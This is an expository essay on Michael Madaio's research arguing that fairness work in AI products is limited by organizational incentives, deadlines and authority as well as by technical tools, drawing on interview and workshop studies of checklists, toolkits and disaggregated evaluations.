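# Michael Madaio's argument that responsible AI is an organizational problem as well as a technical one

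## What Madaio argues and what the argument responds to

Michael Madaio is a human-computer interaction researcher. Much of his work is about what happens when employees who build AI products try to make them fair. He and various co-authors have argued that the difficulties these employees face are partly organizational. Companies set the incentives, deadlines and lines of authority under which people build AI, and better technical tools alone will not overcome those conditions.

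Responsible AI (RAI) is the work inside organizations of finding, measuring and reducing harms that AI systems may cause, including unfairness, opacity and loss of privacy. Madaio's studies deal mostly with unfairness. A fairness-related harm falls unequally on groups of people, as when a product works worse for one group, denies it opportunities or repeats stereotypes about it. He studies practitioners, meaning anyone who helps build or deploy an AI product, including designers and product managers as well as engineers and data scientists.

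### Madaio's career

The question behind Madaio's later work slightly predates his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University. In a 2020 podcast interview, Radical AI's *Checklists and Principles and Values, Oh My!*, he described an earlier project with the Atlanta fire department, which wanted to use its data to improve fire inspections. Adding a commercial real-estate data set that recorded which properties had sprinklers made the predictions of fire risk more accurate. But the data set covered only some properties, and Madaio suggested that wealthier communities usually have data this good. An analyst could build an old inequality into the model by making a seemingly routine choice of data.

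In the summer of 2019, Madaio was an intern at Microsoft Research, where he worked on a study of fairness checklists. He later returned as a postdoctoral researcher in the group that studies fairness, accountability, transparency and ethics in AI. His Google Research profile page lists him as a Senior Research Scientist. Both employers build and sell AI, so this research comes from inside the industry it examines.

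Madaio is still publishing on related questions. *Who Controls the Curriculum for AI?*, a 2026 book chapter, is about participatory design, in which the people a technology affects help to shape it. Madaio warns that in education this method may favour the most powerful communities over those that bear the harm. Google Research's *Google at CHI 2026* (2026) also lists him as a co-author of a paper on how developers of generative AI document their models.

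### From principles to metrics and toolkits

In the late 2010s, companies, governments and international bodies published many statements of principle about AI. Madaio, Stark and colleagues (2020) noted in *Co-Designing Checklists to Understand Organizational Challenges and Opportunities around Fairness in AI* that one survey had counted 84 sets of them. The statements had largely converged on a few ideas such as fairness, transparency, accountability and privacy. This agreement had limited practical use. A data scientist who has to choose between two data sets cannot work out the answer from the word "fairness". Two teams can accept the same principle but apply it in conflicting ways, and nobody will notice as long as the principle stays abstract. Principles can also give a practitioner duties towards several groups, with no guidance on whom to favour when the groups want different things.

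Meanwhile, researchers developed fairness metrics, which measure how differently a system treats or performs for different groups, and algorithms for reducing those differences. They then bundled these into toolkits. A toolkit here means a packaged set of software, guides or exercises meant to help practitioners do ethics or fairness work. An early example is AI Fairness 360, a software library from 2018. Some companies and public agencies also published ethics checklists, many of them organized by principle. The AI fairness checklist from Madaio's 2020 study, a list of actions and questions about fairness, is instead organized by the stages of building an AI system.

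Madaio and his co-authors accept that technical measures are useful, but they worry about technosolutionism, the belief that such measures can solve problems that are also social. In the podcast interview, Madaio adapted the proverb about hammers and nails, saying that to someone with an algorithm, everything looks like a problem for an algorithm.

### What a fairness metric can reveal

The most common way to measure fairness is disaggregated evaluation, which measures a system's performance separately for each demographic group instead of only on average. *Assessing the Fairness of AI Systems* (Madaio, Egede and colleagues, 2022) cites well-known examples. The 2018 Gender Shades project used this method and found that three commercial gender classification systems performed differently by gender and skin tone. A 2020 study found racial disparities in commercial speech-to-text systems.

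Suppose 1,000 people each make one spoken request to a speech-recognition product. It fails for 45 of the 900 users in one group (5%) and 15 of the 100 users in another (15%). The overall failure rate is 60 in 1,000, or 6%. A manager who sees only that figure cannot tell that users in the smaller group are three times as likely to experience a failure.

The average also distorts how much credit a team gets, because a small gain for the larger group can lower it almost as much as a far bigger gain for the smaller group. If the engineers cut the larger group's failure rate from 5% to 4%, the average falls to 5.1%. If they instead close the gap by cutting the smaller group's rate from 15% to 5%, the average falls to 5.0%.

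Splitting the results by group shows the gap, but someone still has to decide how to express it. The gap is ten percentage points as a difference and three to one as a ratio. If the engineers halved both failure rates, the difference would shrink to five points but the ratio would stay the same, so the work would count as progress only if the gap were measured as a difference.

Even now that the team knows about the gap, it may not know who has the authority to delay the launch or which budget will pay for new recordings from the smaller group. The person who raises the problem two weeks before release may reasonably wonder how it will affect their career. Madaio's argument is about these organizational questions.

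### What practitioners said they lacked

Before Madaio's own studies, other researchers had begun asking practitioners whether the new metrics and tools helped them. An early interview study of public-sector teams, in areas such as predictive policing, found that researchers' assumptions often did not match the teams' problems. *Improving Fairness in Machine Learning Systems* (2018), by Holstein, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, was the first systematic study of commercial teams, and they presented it at a conference in 2019. Kenneth Holstein had interned at Microsoft Research the summer before Madaio did, and two of his co-authors, Jennifer Wortman Vaughan and Hanna Wallach, later wrote the checklist study and the 2022 study of fairness measurement with Madaio.

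Holstein and colleagues interviewed 35 practitioners on 25 teams at 10 major companies, then surveyed a broader group of 267. In the main interviews, they asked people to recall times when their team had found a fairness problem, and then to imagine going back to those times with an oracle that could answer any question. They used the oracle so that people would describe what they needed without limiting themselves to tools they believed could exist.

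The answers did not match the research literature well. Academic researchers mostly took the training data as given and tried to correct the model, whereas most interviewees said their teams started with the data. Of the survey respondents whose teams had tried to fix a fairness issue, 73% had tried collecting more training data. Academic methods also tended to assume that a team knows each user's race or gender. Many teams had that information only for a whole school or region, or not at all. One team working on automated hiring built a classifier to guess sex and ethnicity from names and internet addresses, but decided not to use it.

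The available metrics were also a poor fit for products such as chatbots and web search. They were better suited to decisions such as whom to hire, where a team can compare error rates between groups. Sometimes the best remedy had little to do with metrics. For example, when an image captioner kept labelling female doctors as nurses, the team replaced both labels with "healthcare professional".

Holstein and colleagues found problems with organizational priorities as well as inadequate tools. Most interviewees said that their organizations did not generally reward them for fairness work, and they often did it on their own time. In the survey, 21% of respondents said that their team prioritized fairness "a lot" or "a great deal", while 36% chose "not at all".

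The technical and organizational obstacles are hard to separate. Few teams had fairness metrics. Of the roughly 70 respondents who were asked, 23% rated the statement "we have metrics or key performance indicators for fairness" very accurate or better. (A key performance indicator, or KPI, is a measure an organization uses to judge a team or employee.) "It's really hard to fix things that you can't measure," one interviewee said. But people wanted numbers partly to persuade colleagues that a problem existed, which is an organizational use for a technical tool. Some teams had tried to check for unfairness with regional or organization-level data, but soon gave up because they lacked the time and staff to develop a method. The missing method seems to have been both a technical gap and the result of a staffing decision.

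Holstein and colleagues approached teams whose products had already attracted bad press about bias, and asked contacts to pass the invitation on, so they probably reached people who cared more about fairness than most. It is therefore hard to blame the obstacles on indifference among the people interviewed. The percentages are also weak evidence about the industry as a whole, then or now.

### The argument in its parts

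Madaio later opened the abstract of a Princeton talk by observing that new examples of unfair AI kept appearing despite all the principles and toolkits, and he promised to discuss the "organizational dynamics" that affect responsible AI work. These examples do not establish that the problem is organizational, because harms would also persist if the toolkits were merely bad. Holstein's interviews give some reason to think that many were a poor fit. The case for an organizational explanation has to come from what practitioners reported about their workplaces.

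Those reports fall roughly into four groups. The grouping draws on several co-authored papers, and no single paper lists it.

The first factor is incentives. Companies judge teams by measures such as revenue, speed and the number of people who adopt a product. If fairness is not among the measures, working on it leaves a team less time for the work it is judged on. In the invented speech example, a team judged by the average failure rate has little to gain from helping the 100 users.

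Launch deadlines make this worse. Reflecting in 2022 on the checklist study, Madaio and colleagues wrote that the pressure to ship quickly conflicted with the time fairness work takes. A disaggregated evaluation, for example, is slow if the team has to collect data from people it has never recorded before. The researchers also wrote that practitioners thought raising concerns could hurt them socially and put promotions at risk.

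Team structure matters because fairness work is spread across different jobs. The engineer who spots a gap may not control data collection, and the person who does may answer to another manager. Somebody has to do the planning, negotiating and adapting that make other work possible. Researchers call this articulation work, and it often goes unrecognized. In the podcast interview, Madaio said many practitioners described the burden of speaking up as falling on individuals, sometimes the same team member every time. He objected to existing checklists partly because many treated ethics as a task one person could complete alone.

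The last part is the power to decide. In his summary of *Assessing the Fairness of AI Systems*, Madaio (2022) reported that participants repeatedly said that business imperatives dictated the resources for their fairness work. In *Pragmatic Fairness*, Smith, Madaio and colleagues (2025) identified three constraints among a different group of experts: competing interests, a lack of power or access, and the need to get buy-in from others. They found that people under these constraints settle for a satisfactory evaluation instead of an ideal one.

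The evidence for this comes mainly from interviews and workshops. A practitioner who says that a deadline stopped the work is giving a belief about the cause. The practitioner is well placed to judge and may well be right, but the interviewer cannot see what would have happened with another month, or with a better metric and the same deadline. None of these papers measures the effect of organizational causes relative to technical ones.

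### A moderate claim and a strong one

Readers can take a moderate or a strong claim from this work. The moderate claim is that technical tools are necessary but insufficient, because a team needs a way to find the gap between 5% and 15% and also the time, money and authority to address it. The strong claim is that organizational limits matter more than missing metrics, so a company that wants fairer products should change its incentives and lines of authority before it buys or builds another tool.

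The papers mostly make the moderate claim. In *Seeing Like a Toolkit*, Wong, Madaio and Merrill (2022) say that creating toolkits "will not be sufficient to address ethical issues", but they also recommend ways to improve toolkits, which suggests they think tools matter. Holstein and colleagues likewise wrote that technical research must be accompanied by changes to organizational processes, policies and education. The strong claim goes further, and the number of practitioners who bring up deadlines and careers is weak evidence for it. How often people mention an obstacle is a poor measure of its size, particularly when the researchers have asked about organizational context.

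The claims also need different evidence. A few well-documented cases in which a team had a suitable metric, saw a gap and could not act on it would show that metrics are sometimes insufficient. Testing the strong claim would require comparing teams given a better metric but the same deadlines and authority with teams given more time and authority but no new metric, to see which group ended up with the fairer product. The results would still be hard to interpret, because a team with more time might use it to build the metric it lacked.

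## Checklists and toolkits: what they can and cannot change

In their 2020 study, Madaio and colleagues designed a fairness checklist and used the design process to find out what got in the way of fairness work. A company can give a team a checklist without changing anyone's deadlines or incentives, the conditions Madaio thinks matter. But he and his colleagues came to think that a checklist could change some of those conditions if leaders supported it.

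### How practitioners helped to design the checklist

The researchers recruited 48 practitioners from 12 technology companies, who worked on 37 products, services or consulting engagements. Fifteen were product or program managers, 13 were data scientists or machine-learning engineers, and the rest included designers, software engineers and consultants. The researchers advertised on mailing lists and social media and asked people to pass the message on, so the sample probably leans towards people who already cared about fairness.

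Madaio and his colleagues began with 14 interviews about how teams found and dealt with fairness problems. Meanwhile, two of the researchers and others at Microsoft drafted a checklist from existing checklists and earlier research.

The researchers then took the draft to 38 people, some of whom they had already interviewed, in two rounds of 90-minute co-design workshops. In the first round (8 workshops, 19 participants), people put notes beside items they wanted to change and coloured dots beside items that would be especially easy or hard for their team. The researchers revised the draft and turned the comments into storyboards (short drawn scenes) of teams using a checklist well or badly. In the second round (19 workshops, 21 participants), people commented on the new draft, reacted to the storyboards and drew their own ideal versions.

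### What the checklist asks of a team

The finished *AI Fairness Checklist*, by Madaio and colleagues, has six stages: Envision, Define, Prototype, Build, Launch and Evolve. Each stage has suggested times for working through the items, such as design reviews and go/no-go discussions. Most are meetings that teams already hold, because participants felt strongly that a checklist had to fit their existing work.

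One item in the Envision stage is "Scrutinize resulting system vision for potential fairness-related harms to stakeholder groups". The team is supposed to consider several types of harm, who will gain or lose power, and which benefits it would give up to reduce the harm. If it cannot change the plan enough, it should document why and consider abandoning development.

The later stages require measurement, but the team decides what to measure. In the Define stage, the team behind the invented speech-recognition product, which fails for 5% of one group and 15% of another, would choose a fairness criterion and an acceptable deviation from it, perhaps a gap of no more than three percentage points. In the Prototype stage, it would find a gap of ten points and have to revise the product, or explain in writing why it could not and consider stopping.

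The checklist does not set thresholds. Most earlier ethics checklists asked yes-or-no questions, and Madaio and colleagues thought this format made hard decisions look like simple compliance. People disagree about what fairness is, and nobody can list in advance the steps that every product will need. The researchers therefore chose words like "scrutinize" to prompt discussion. They also warned teams that completing the items "will not guarantee fairness" and told them to add, revise or remove items as needed.

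Because of this openness, a team in a hurry can set the acceptable deviation high enough to pass its own test, and a colleague who objects has no outside standard to cite.

### Advocates and the cost of speaking up

Few participants described any formal process for fairness. One said an engineer would occasionally notice something that looked unfair and talk it over with the others. Whether a team dealt with a problem could depend on who happened to sit near whom. Even teams that assessed fairness before release typically did not monitor it afterwards, although they monitored other aspects of the product's performance.

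One software engineer said, "I get paid to go fast," and explained that competitors released something every week. Another participant said there was no set point for raising concerns, so a person could do it only "by being this annoying squeaky wheel". A designer recalled a panel where senior employees told a room of junior designers to do the ethical thing and not worry about their careers, which the designer thought was easy advice for a senior person to give.

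Madaio and colleagues concluded that fairness work depended on passionate individual advocates, and that companies praised such work without rewarding it. They defended checklists as "organizational infrastructure" that could make raising a concern an ordinary part of the job. One participant wanted something like the "big red button" in software security, which anyone could press without being labelled a troublemaker. Another said that busy teams drop unofficial tasks first, so a formal process could also protect time for fairness work.

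The best example came from accessibility, the work of making products usable by disabled people. A participant said that once the company had an accessibility checklist, it no longer mattered if only one person asked for a review. Teams at first released products despite accessibility problems, but later held such products back.

This is one person's recollection, and the company's leaders may have changed their priorities at the same time. Many participants believed that a fairness checklist would work only if leaders made fairness a priority. If they are right, a checklist can let a junior employee use authority that leaders have already given to fairness work, but cannot create that authority. The study did not test this. The researchers planned to try the checklist with teams later, so the benefits they reported are what participants expected.

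### Lessons from aviation and surgery

Other industries have used checklists for much longer. After several airline crashes in the 1980s that involved misused checklists, researchers studied how pilots used them. As Madaio and colleagues recount, aircraft manufacturers often wrote the checklists, and airlines seldom adapted them to their own procedures. Pilots skipped or combined items when they thought another check covered them, and so missed critical actions. The researchers called the checklist only the "outer shell" of the problem and recommended fitting checklists to each airline's culture and procedures.

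Surgeons initially refused to use checklists. Later studies found that the checklists worked better when hospitals matched them to people's roles and involved staff in designing them. Nurses also felt more able to raise safety concerns after hospitals introduced checklists, and surgeons were more likely to listen. This change is probably the closest precedent for what Madaio and his co-authors hoped to do for fairness advocates.

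The comparison gives good reason to think that culture and workflow matter, since checklists failed even where everyone agreed on the steps. It is weaker evidence that a fairness checklist would succeed. A pilot can check whether a switch is in the right position, but fairness has no equivalent check. Madaio and his co-authors preferred a comparison with structural engineering, where checklists make sure the right people have met and discussed the risks. But they acknowledged that little research has examined whether those checklists work.

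### Box-ticking and the wish for numbers

Several participants worried that teams would complete a fairness checklist superficially. One remembered people ticking off a security checklist and wrongly assuming that their software was secure. A product manager said that any item with a numerical target would be "easy to game". Some also feared technosolutionism, because a company might encourage engineers to look for a purely technical fix.

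But participants also wanted fairness included in the metrics companies use to judge teams. The same product manager who worried about gaming said fairness work would not move "any of the top-line metrics" and that its benefit to users was hard to prove. Without such evidence, the manager could not properly justify the resources. Another manager imagined showing a vice president a quarterly list of product managers rated green, yellow or red on fairness, so the vice president could ask what was wrong and offer help.

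As in Holstein's interviews, missing metrics and weak incentives were partly the same problem, because better metrics could strengthen the position of someone advocating for fairness, and a company that rewarded fairness would have a reason to develop them.

Making fairness a key performance indicator would also give people a stronger motive to game it. If the company judged the speech team only by the gap between the two groups' failure rates, the team could meet its target by letting the larger group's rate rise from 5% to 15%, which would make the groups equal without helping anyone.

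### What 27 toolkits left out

Madaio next asked what other ethics tools assumed about the workplaces they were meant for. In May and June 2021, Wong and colleagues gathered toolkits from research papers and from web searches like those a practitioner might run. They found 57 candidates and kept 27, excluding, for example, classroom materials and toolkits that few people seemed to use. They wanted a varied set and did not try to make it representative. Technology companies produced 16 of the 27. The three researchers divided the toolkits among themselves, noted what each one assumed about its users and their organizations, and grouped the passages into themes.

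Most of the toolkits were for developers and data scientists, even when their documentation described fairness as a social problem too. Many worked only inside machine-learning software, which would exclude most designers and members of the public. Toolkits often recommended consulting people a system might harm, but gave little guidance on how to find them or work with them. They mostly treated affected people as sources of information, without giving them any power over the design.

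The toolkits were similarly vague about power inside the company. Many relied on an individual noticing a problem, or on a team reaching agreement through discussion. One set of cards from the design firm IDEO advised that all team members should feel empowered to raise a "Pause flag". But the "annoying squeaky wheel" in the checklist study already knew how to object and lacked a way to do it without social consequences. Only one of the 27 toolkits had resources to support workplace organizing.

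Wong and colleagues also found that many toolkits encouraged solutionism. One, for example, would rate a model as fair if it passed all of the toolkit's fairness metrics. Others were more careful, such as AI Fairness 360, whose documentation included a caveat that its metrics do not capture everything about fairness. The researchers argued that a discussion exercise can be solutionist too, if it implies that a company can add a meeting and leave its values and business model unchanged.

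This criticism partly applies to the 2020 checklist, which also relies heavily on discussion. It tells teams to seek input from affected groups at several stages, although most of the practitioners who helped design it thought this would be difficult, often because they lacked the resources. It does tell teams to escalate some potential harms to leadership, but it cannot make leaders act.

Wong and his co-authors recommended that toolkit designers support the non-technical parts of ethics work, help users engage people without technical backgrounds, and treat ethics as a problem for collective action. A toolkit could include an exercise for mapping who has power over a decision, or information about unions and walkouts. It could also help practitioners present ethics as good for business, but the researchers warned that business priorities might then undermine the ethical aims.

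These findings come from reading the toolkits, so they cannot show how people use them. A data scientist might learn something valuable from a toolkit that does not cover office politics.

### What practitioners did with toolkits

For *Fairness Toolkits, A Checkbox Culture?*, a study of toolkits in use, Balayn, Yurrita and colleagues (2023) interviewed 30 machine-learning practitioners, 20 of whom had already used either AI Fairness 360 or Fairlearn, a similar software library. All 30 talked through how they would build a model to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days. The ten who had used neither toolkit then had a tutorial on one of them and did a similar task about the use of medical services.

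The tutorial seemed to help. The newcomers had not thought on their own about whether their model's outputs might be unfair, but after the tutorial they discussed possible unfairness, compared metrics and considered ways to reduce unfairness. The researchers saw no sign, however, that the toolkits made people more or less likely to consider wider questions of harm, such as whether the hospital should use such a model at all.

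Some people also trusted the toolkits too much. They ran every available metric without asking what each one meant, or declared a model satisfactory once certain values looked acceptable. Six of the ten newcomers to fairness did this, as did four of the nine people with some experience and two of the eleven with the most. One participant said that for many companies fairness was "just a small checkbox".

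The difference between newcomers and experienced people suggests that training matters, along with tools and incentives, although the groups were small and may have differed in other ways. Participants also described organizational obstacles much like those in Madaio's studies. Some did fairness work as volunteers within their companies, few knew of any clear division of responsibility, and the people who requested a model often had the final say on whether to deploy it.

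It is hard to credit the toolkits with all of the newcomers' improvement, because the newcomers had also spent part of the session answering questions about harm. One of them said that this discussion had changed their view more than the toolkit had. Participants were also unpaid volunteers, and many wanted to learn about the subject. *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (2025) points out that motivated people are more likely to volunteer for evaluations of responsible AI tools, so the tools' effect on everyone else is uncertain.

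### Adapting the checklist to real teams

Adapting the 2020 checklist was left to each team, and *Tinker, Tailor, Configure, Customize* (Madaio, Chen and colleagues, 2024) examines what that involved. The researchers interviewed 13 practitioners from seven organizations for about an hour each. Participants described a recent project, then thought aloud while customizing the checklist and sketching how their team would use it. Only three had used this checklist before, so most of the others were imagining what they would do. This is a reason to be cautious about how *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) interprets the study, which it takes as evidence that practitioners now build such checklists into their work.

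Adapting the checklist took a lot of articulation work. Teams had to decide which items to keep and add concerns specific to their field, such as the privacy of patient records. They also had to fit the checklist into their project-management software and existing reviews. One participant wanted to attach it to the privacy review, because colleagues were already tired of reviews. The researchers saw a risk that fairness would then become a minor part of privacy.

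Someone also had to turn broad questions into tasks. One participant loved the item about who gains and loses power from a system, but expected colleagues to reply, "what do I do about that?" Madaio and colleagues found that employers and co-workers undervalued this kind of work. The researchers also expected it to become more common as teams built products on large pretrained models. Those teams start partway through the checklist's stages and may not know what data the model's developer used.

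Participants thought the effort of adapting the checklist together could make colleagues more aware of possible harms and give them a shared language. One said that an early conversation about race and gender had become a useful shorthand. When someone later asked why the model included those characteristics, the team could recall that it needed them to measure how effects differed between groups.

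Participants were much less sure who should be in charge of the checklist. Most expected product or program managers to adapt it, but one said, "we don't have a clear owner of this". Some wanted an expert to approve each completed item, though few knew anyone at their organization with enough expertise. Another participant feared that putting a compliance officer in charge would turn the checklist into "busywork". This participant said it was useful only to people who engaged with it in good faith, and did not know how to get a company to engage that way.

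The same uncertainty affected the decision to release a product. Under the checklist, a team that cannot fix a serious problem should consider stopping development. Participants did not know who had the authority to make that decision, and the data scientists who measured the problem often lacked it.

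## Who chooses the measurements and who can act on them

In the checklist research, the people who measured a problem often had no authority to stop the release. Many practitioners also have limited control over what they measure. For the 2022 study of disaggregated evaluations, Madaio and colleagues asked teams to plan an evaluation of their own product and looked at where they had trouble planning it.

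Thirty-three practitioners from ten teams at three technology companies took part. The researchers interviewed a manager or other member of each team, then ran two 90-minute online workshops with the team, two to six weeks apart. Seven teams completed the workshops, six of which worked on language products such as chatbots and text prediction. The researchers encouraged teams to continue planning between sessions, but none did. The study covered only the planning stage, so it shows how people expected to choose measurements, not what they later found.

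### What counts as good performance

Choosing a metric was easy for teams whose field already had a standard one, such as word error rate in speech recognition, but most teams had no such standard. A text-prediction team usually counted how often users accepted its suggestions, but one member said "usage is not a success metric". If one group accepts fewer suggestions, the suggestions may be worse for that group, or its members may prefer to type. The team created new metrics for output quality and for how catastrophic the failures were. Other teams also created new metrics, then disagreed about whether to use them in the evaluation.

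This difficulty is mostly technical, since a team with no deadline would still have to work out what a good prediction is. The organizational difficulty is clearer for a team building a fraud detector for money-transfer companies. The fraud specialists wanted a strict model, while the business side wanted one that flagged fewer clients, and a participant said the dispute "came close to becoming a literal fight". The team eventually got the two sides to talk about overall performance, but it felt unable to choose a fairness metric without consulting them again. The people whose transfers the system might wrongly flag had no part in these talks. The team's technical manager said that "the customer defines what is the best metric", referring to the transfer company.

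### Which groups to measure

Teams then had to decide whose results to look at separately. This was difficult partly because a team whose product works in many countries may not know which groups are marginalized in each. Participants wanted to ask experts and the people affected, but their usual procedures involved only customers and users, often just for product feedback. One manager, whose company was launching in many places at once, described the pace as "the gas pedal is to the metal". Without outside advice, teams relied on their own members' experiences and identities.

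Every team listed more groups than one evaluation could cover, so the researchers asked each team how it would rank them. The question caused more debate than any other part of the workshops. Some participants wanted to start with the most severe harms, but they had to guess at severity, and one suggested multiplying the harm by the percentage of users in the group. That rule favours large groups. In the invented speech-recognition example, a harm rated 1 for each of 900 users scores 900, while a harm rated 5 for each of 100 users scores 500.

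Three of the seven teams also considered how easy a problem would be to fix. One participant mentioned British English, for which the team could improve its system quickly, although British English speakers are unlikely to get the worst service. Others imagined the newspaper headlines a failure might cause. This can help teams identify a group that needs help, and one participant thought that failing speakers of African American English would rank high on harm and fairly high on bad publicity. But this method favours people who can make a complaint go viral, and it often works only after the harm has happened.

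Business priorities had the most systematic influence. On almost every team, participants said their company sorted markets into tiers by commercial opportunity and launched in the top tier first. A product manager pointed out that if a tool makes people more productive and speakers of a lower-tier language get it two years late, the gap in opportunity widens. Evaluations that follow the same order would widen it further. A group that brings in little revenue would get no evaluation, so nobody would find or fix the failures that affect it. Its members would then have less reason to use the product, which would keep them a low priority. Madaio and colleagues warned that such priorities could compound existing inequities, though their workshops cannot show how often this happens.

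### Where the data comes from

A disaggregated evaluation needs enough examples from each group, labeled by group membership. Small samples give imprecise estimates. If a speech recognizer fails for 3 of 20 speakers, the observed failure rate is 15%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 38%. The examples also have to vary as much as real users do.

Many teams could not get such data. Their companies restricted the collection of personal information, and one participant doubted there was any approved way to collect what a fairness evaluation needed. Another said there was no budget for more data. These obstacles are organizational, but they are not only a failure of priorities, since privacy rules also protect the people whose race or gender a team wants to record.

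Several teams considered asking their own colleagues for data, which would be quick and would let them get consent. But one participant noted that this would capture only "people who type like us, talk like us", so the evaluation might miss the users for whom the product works worst.

### The wish for central guidance

Participants wanted their companies to settle some of these questions centrally. One asked for a company-wide list of demographic groups that every product must serve well. Another proposed a central store of data that any team could use to test for bias. These requests make sense because teams were solving the same problems separately.

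Madaio and colleagues were sceptical of this solution. A single list may not suit every product, and the groups that matter may differ between countries. The list would also come from companies that already put valuable customers first, so it might leave out the people teams were overlooking. They also suspected that some participants wanted the company to relieve them of responsibility for hard choices.

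One participant suggested that the company write the list and each team decide which groups mattered most for its product. A team that had not considered the list would be "missing a requirement". This would address some of the differences between products and make the evaluation harder to skip, but it would not change who writes the list.

Leaders wanted evidence of harm before they would fund an evaluation, but teams needed the evaluation to get that evidence. One manager hoped for a case study of a team elsewhere that had found and fixed a gap, to show leaders that the work could succeed.

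### How much of the problem is technical

Some problems with metrics would remain even in a company with ideal incentives, because reasonable definitions of fairness can conflict mathematically. This counts against the strong claim that organizational limits matter more than technical ones.

Suppose a fraud detector checks 1,000 transfers from group A, of which 100 are fraudulent, and 1,000 from group B, of which 20 are fraudulent. In both groups it catches 80% of the fraud and wrongly flags 5% of the honest transfers, so its error rates are equal. In group A it flags 80 fraudulent transfers and 45 honest ones, so 36% of the flagged transfers are honest. In group B it flags 16 fraudulent transfers and 49 honest ones, so 75% are honest. As long as the detector flags some honest transfers and fraud is more common in one group, the team cannot equalize both the error rates and the share of flagged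 transfers that are honest, even with more time or authority.

Evidence from teams with more organizational support is consistent with this. For *Fairness-in-the-Workflow* (2025), Yan, Harvey and colleagues interviewed 11 people in 2022 who built recommender systems, the software that chooses which products, posts or songs to show someone, at seven large companies. Every company had a fairness team, but participants still struggled to define fairness, and one described having thousands of user groups to consider. Participants typically wrote more than five new metrics for a project. They also could not find every problem before launch, because what a recommender shows depends partly on how people respond to it.

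But all 11 spent 10% or less of their time on fairness, and one had found little useful research, partly because they lacked time to look. Half had trouble reusing their colleagues' old metrics because nobody had documented them well. Some apparent technical difficulties may therefore come from a lack of time. *Practitioner Insights on Fairness Requirements in the AI Development Life Cycle* (2025), another interview study, found similarly inconsistent definitions and documentation, and some participants used ordinary performance metrics in place of fairness metrics.

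I would not rank the two kinds of obstacle on this evidence. The organizational argument is most convincing when several options are mathematically defensible and someone has to choose one. In the fraud case, the transfer company had far more say in that choice than the people sending money.

### Bridging between roles

Even after a team has chosen a metric, the people who can calculate it may not know what it means for users. In *Investigating Practices and Opportunities for Cross-functional Collaboration around AI Fairness*, Deng, Yildirim and colleagues (2023), including Madaio, studied how practitioners deal with this. They spoke to 23 practitioners from 17 companies. Seventeen gave interviews, 12 joined workshops, and six did both. All had already worked on fairness with colleagues in other roles, so the study provides little evidence about people who avoid the subject.

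One common activity, which the researchers called "bridging", was helping people in different jobs understand each other well enough to evaluate a product together. Data scientists tended to look at a model's outputs, while designers and product managers knew more about users' concerns. One product manager turned some regular team meetings into "co-evaluation meetings", where engineers and product staff reviewed the model's false positives and false negatives and agreed on what they meant for the product. A data scientist worked with user researchers on a glossary that explained fairness metrics through situations in healthcare.

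Bridging addresses a gap in expertise, and a better toolkit might make it easier, but it also takes time that companies often do not provide. A machine-learning engineer at a small firm kept getting the same questions about fairness, so they wrote a crash course in their spare time. This work was nobody's job, but the company later made the course standard material for new employees.

Most participants' organizations did not count fairness work in annual reviews, and colleagues underestimated the effort it took. When a designer scheduled another fairness workshop, a data scientist asked whether they didn't already do that and "get the answer". The engineer who wrote the crash course was frustrated that others dodged responsibility, but as a woman of colour she often felt uncomfortable lecturing them about it. Deng and colleagues recommended that companies count this work in their performance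 indicators, but acknowledged that fairness is hard to quantify.

A dedicated fairness team does not necessarily remove the need for bridging. Yan and colleagues found that recommender engineers still had trouble understanding their fairness teams, which usually became involved after a model had gone live for testing. Most engineers could decide whether to act on the fairness team's advice. They got on much better with legal teams, which were involved from the start and, in one engineer's words, gave "a clear 'no'" when they objected.

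This contrast seems to support Madaio's view that authority matters. However, the legal teams also joined earlier and had clearer rules, so the interviews cannot show how much the power to refuse contributed. A fairness team with a veto but no clear standard might just cause more arguments.

### Piggybacking on other priorities

Practitioners who lacked support sometimes attached fairness to something their company already cared about, which Deng and colleagues called "piggybacking". At one company, a data scientist's team repeatedly failed to get approval for a fairness checklist. The company already required every product team to answer ten privacy questions before a launch, so the data scientist's team allied with the privacy team and added questions about fairness to the form. Nobody had to persuade product teams to fill it in. People elsewhere in the company then got in touch to say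 they wanted to work on fairness too.

Other practitioners relied on their colleagues' respect for numbers. One product manager rated models from 1 to 10 and gave low scores to those without any fairness analysis, because engineers "just don't like low scores". Another found that metrics from a toolkit made it much easier to talk to data scientists.

The manager who used toolkit metrics worried that the numbers lost "a lot of nuances of fairness". The data scientist doubted that relying on the privacy team was sustainable and wanted leaders to fund fairness work properly. Using privacy procedures for fairness work is also awkward because, in the 2022 study, privacy rules were one of the things that kept teams from collecting demographic data. The tactic needs an established process, and all the participants who had used it worked at companies with at least 25,000 employees.

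### Settling for a satisfactory evaluation

*Pragmatic Fairness* describes what happens when experts design evaluations within such limits. Smith and colleagues interviewed 21 experts on fairness or recommender systems, 11 from industry and 10 from academia, and identified three constraints. Smith's doctoral dissertation, *Measuring the Immeasurable* (2025), includes this study and gives many examples of these constraints.

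Competing interests are one constraint on acting on measurements. Evaluators often work separately from the team that owns the model, and that team may tell them to come back in three to six months. Improving results for one group can also make them worse for another, as when a music service promotes new artists whom some listeners do not want to hear.

Evaluators may also lack power or access. Their superiors may choose the definition of fairness, and they may have no demographic data. One expert said that asking users about unreleased features was too great a publicity risk. Organizations that buy AI systems can have even less access. *Fairness Theatre* (2026) argues that buying from a vendor removes the access to training data and model internals that many fairness methods assume, and that contractual rights to audit a system are often ineffective.

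Evaluators need buy-in from leaders. Experts said this meant connecting fairness to revenue, or at least not threatening revenue, and choosing metrics that were easy to explain. Even well-meaning colleagues had other work that was more likely to get them promoted.

People respond to these constraints by "satisficing", a term from the economist Herbert Simon that combines "satisfy" and "suffice". They look for an evaluation that is good enough to be worth doing. An evaluator without demographic data might calculate a Gini coefficient, which measures how unequally a recommender distributes exposure among artists. This can reveal that a few artists get nearly all the exposure. But it cannot show whether women or minority artists are among those who get little, because the coefficient stays the same if two artists swap their amounts of exposure.

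Satisficing also affects what a team does with the results. An expert who worked on a social feed described improving fairness for people who write posts, as long as readers' engagement fell by no more than a fraction of a percent. Suppose a music service will accept losing at most 0.5% of listening time. Version A of its recommender raises small producers' share of recommendations from 10% to 14% and reduces listening time by 0.4%. Version B raises the share to 25% and reduces listening time by 1.2%. The team has to choose A. If the company had required a share of at least 20% and asked for as much listening as possible, the team would have chosen B. The measurements are the same in both cases, so the outcome depends on who sets the limit and which measurement they apply it to.

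### A remedy or an accommodation?

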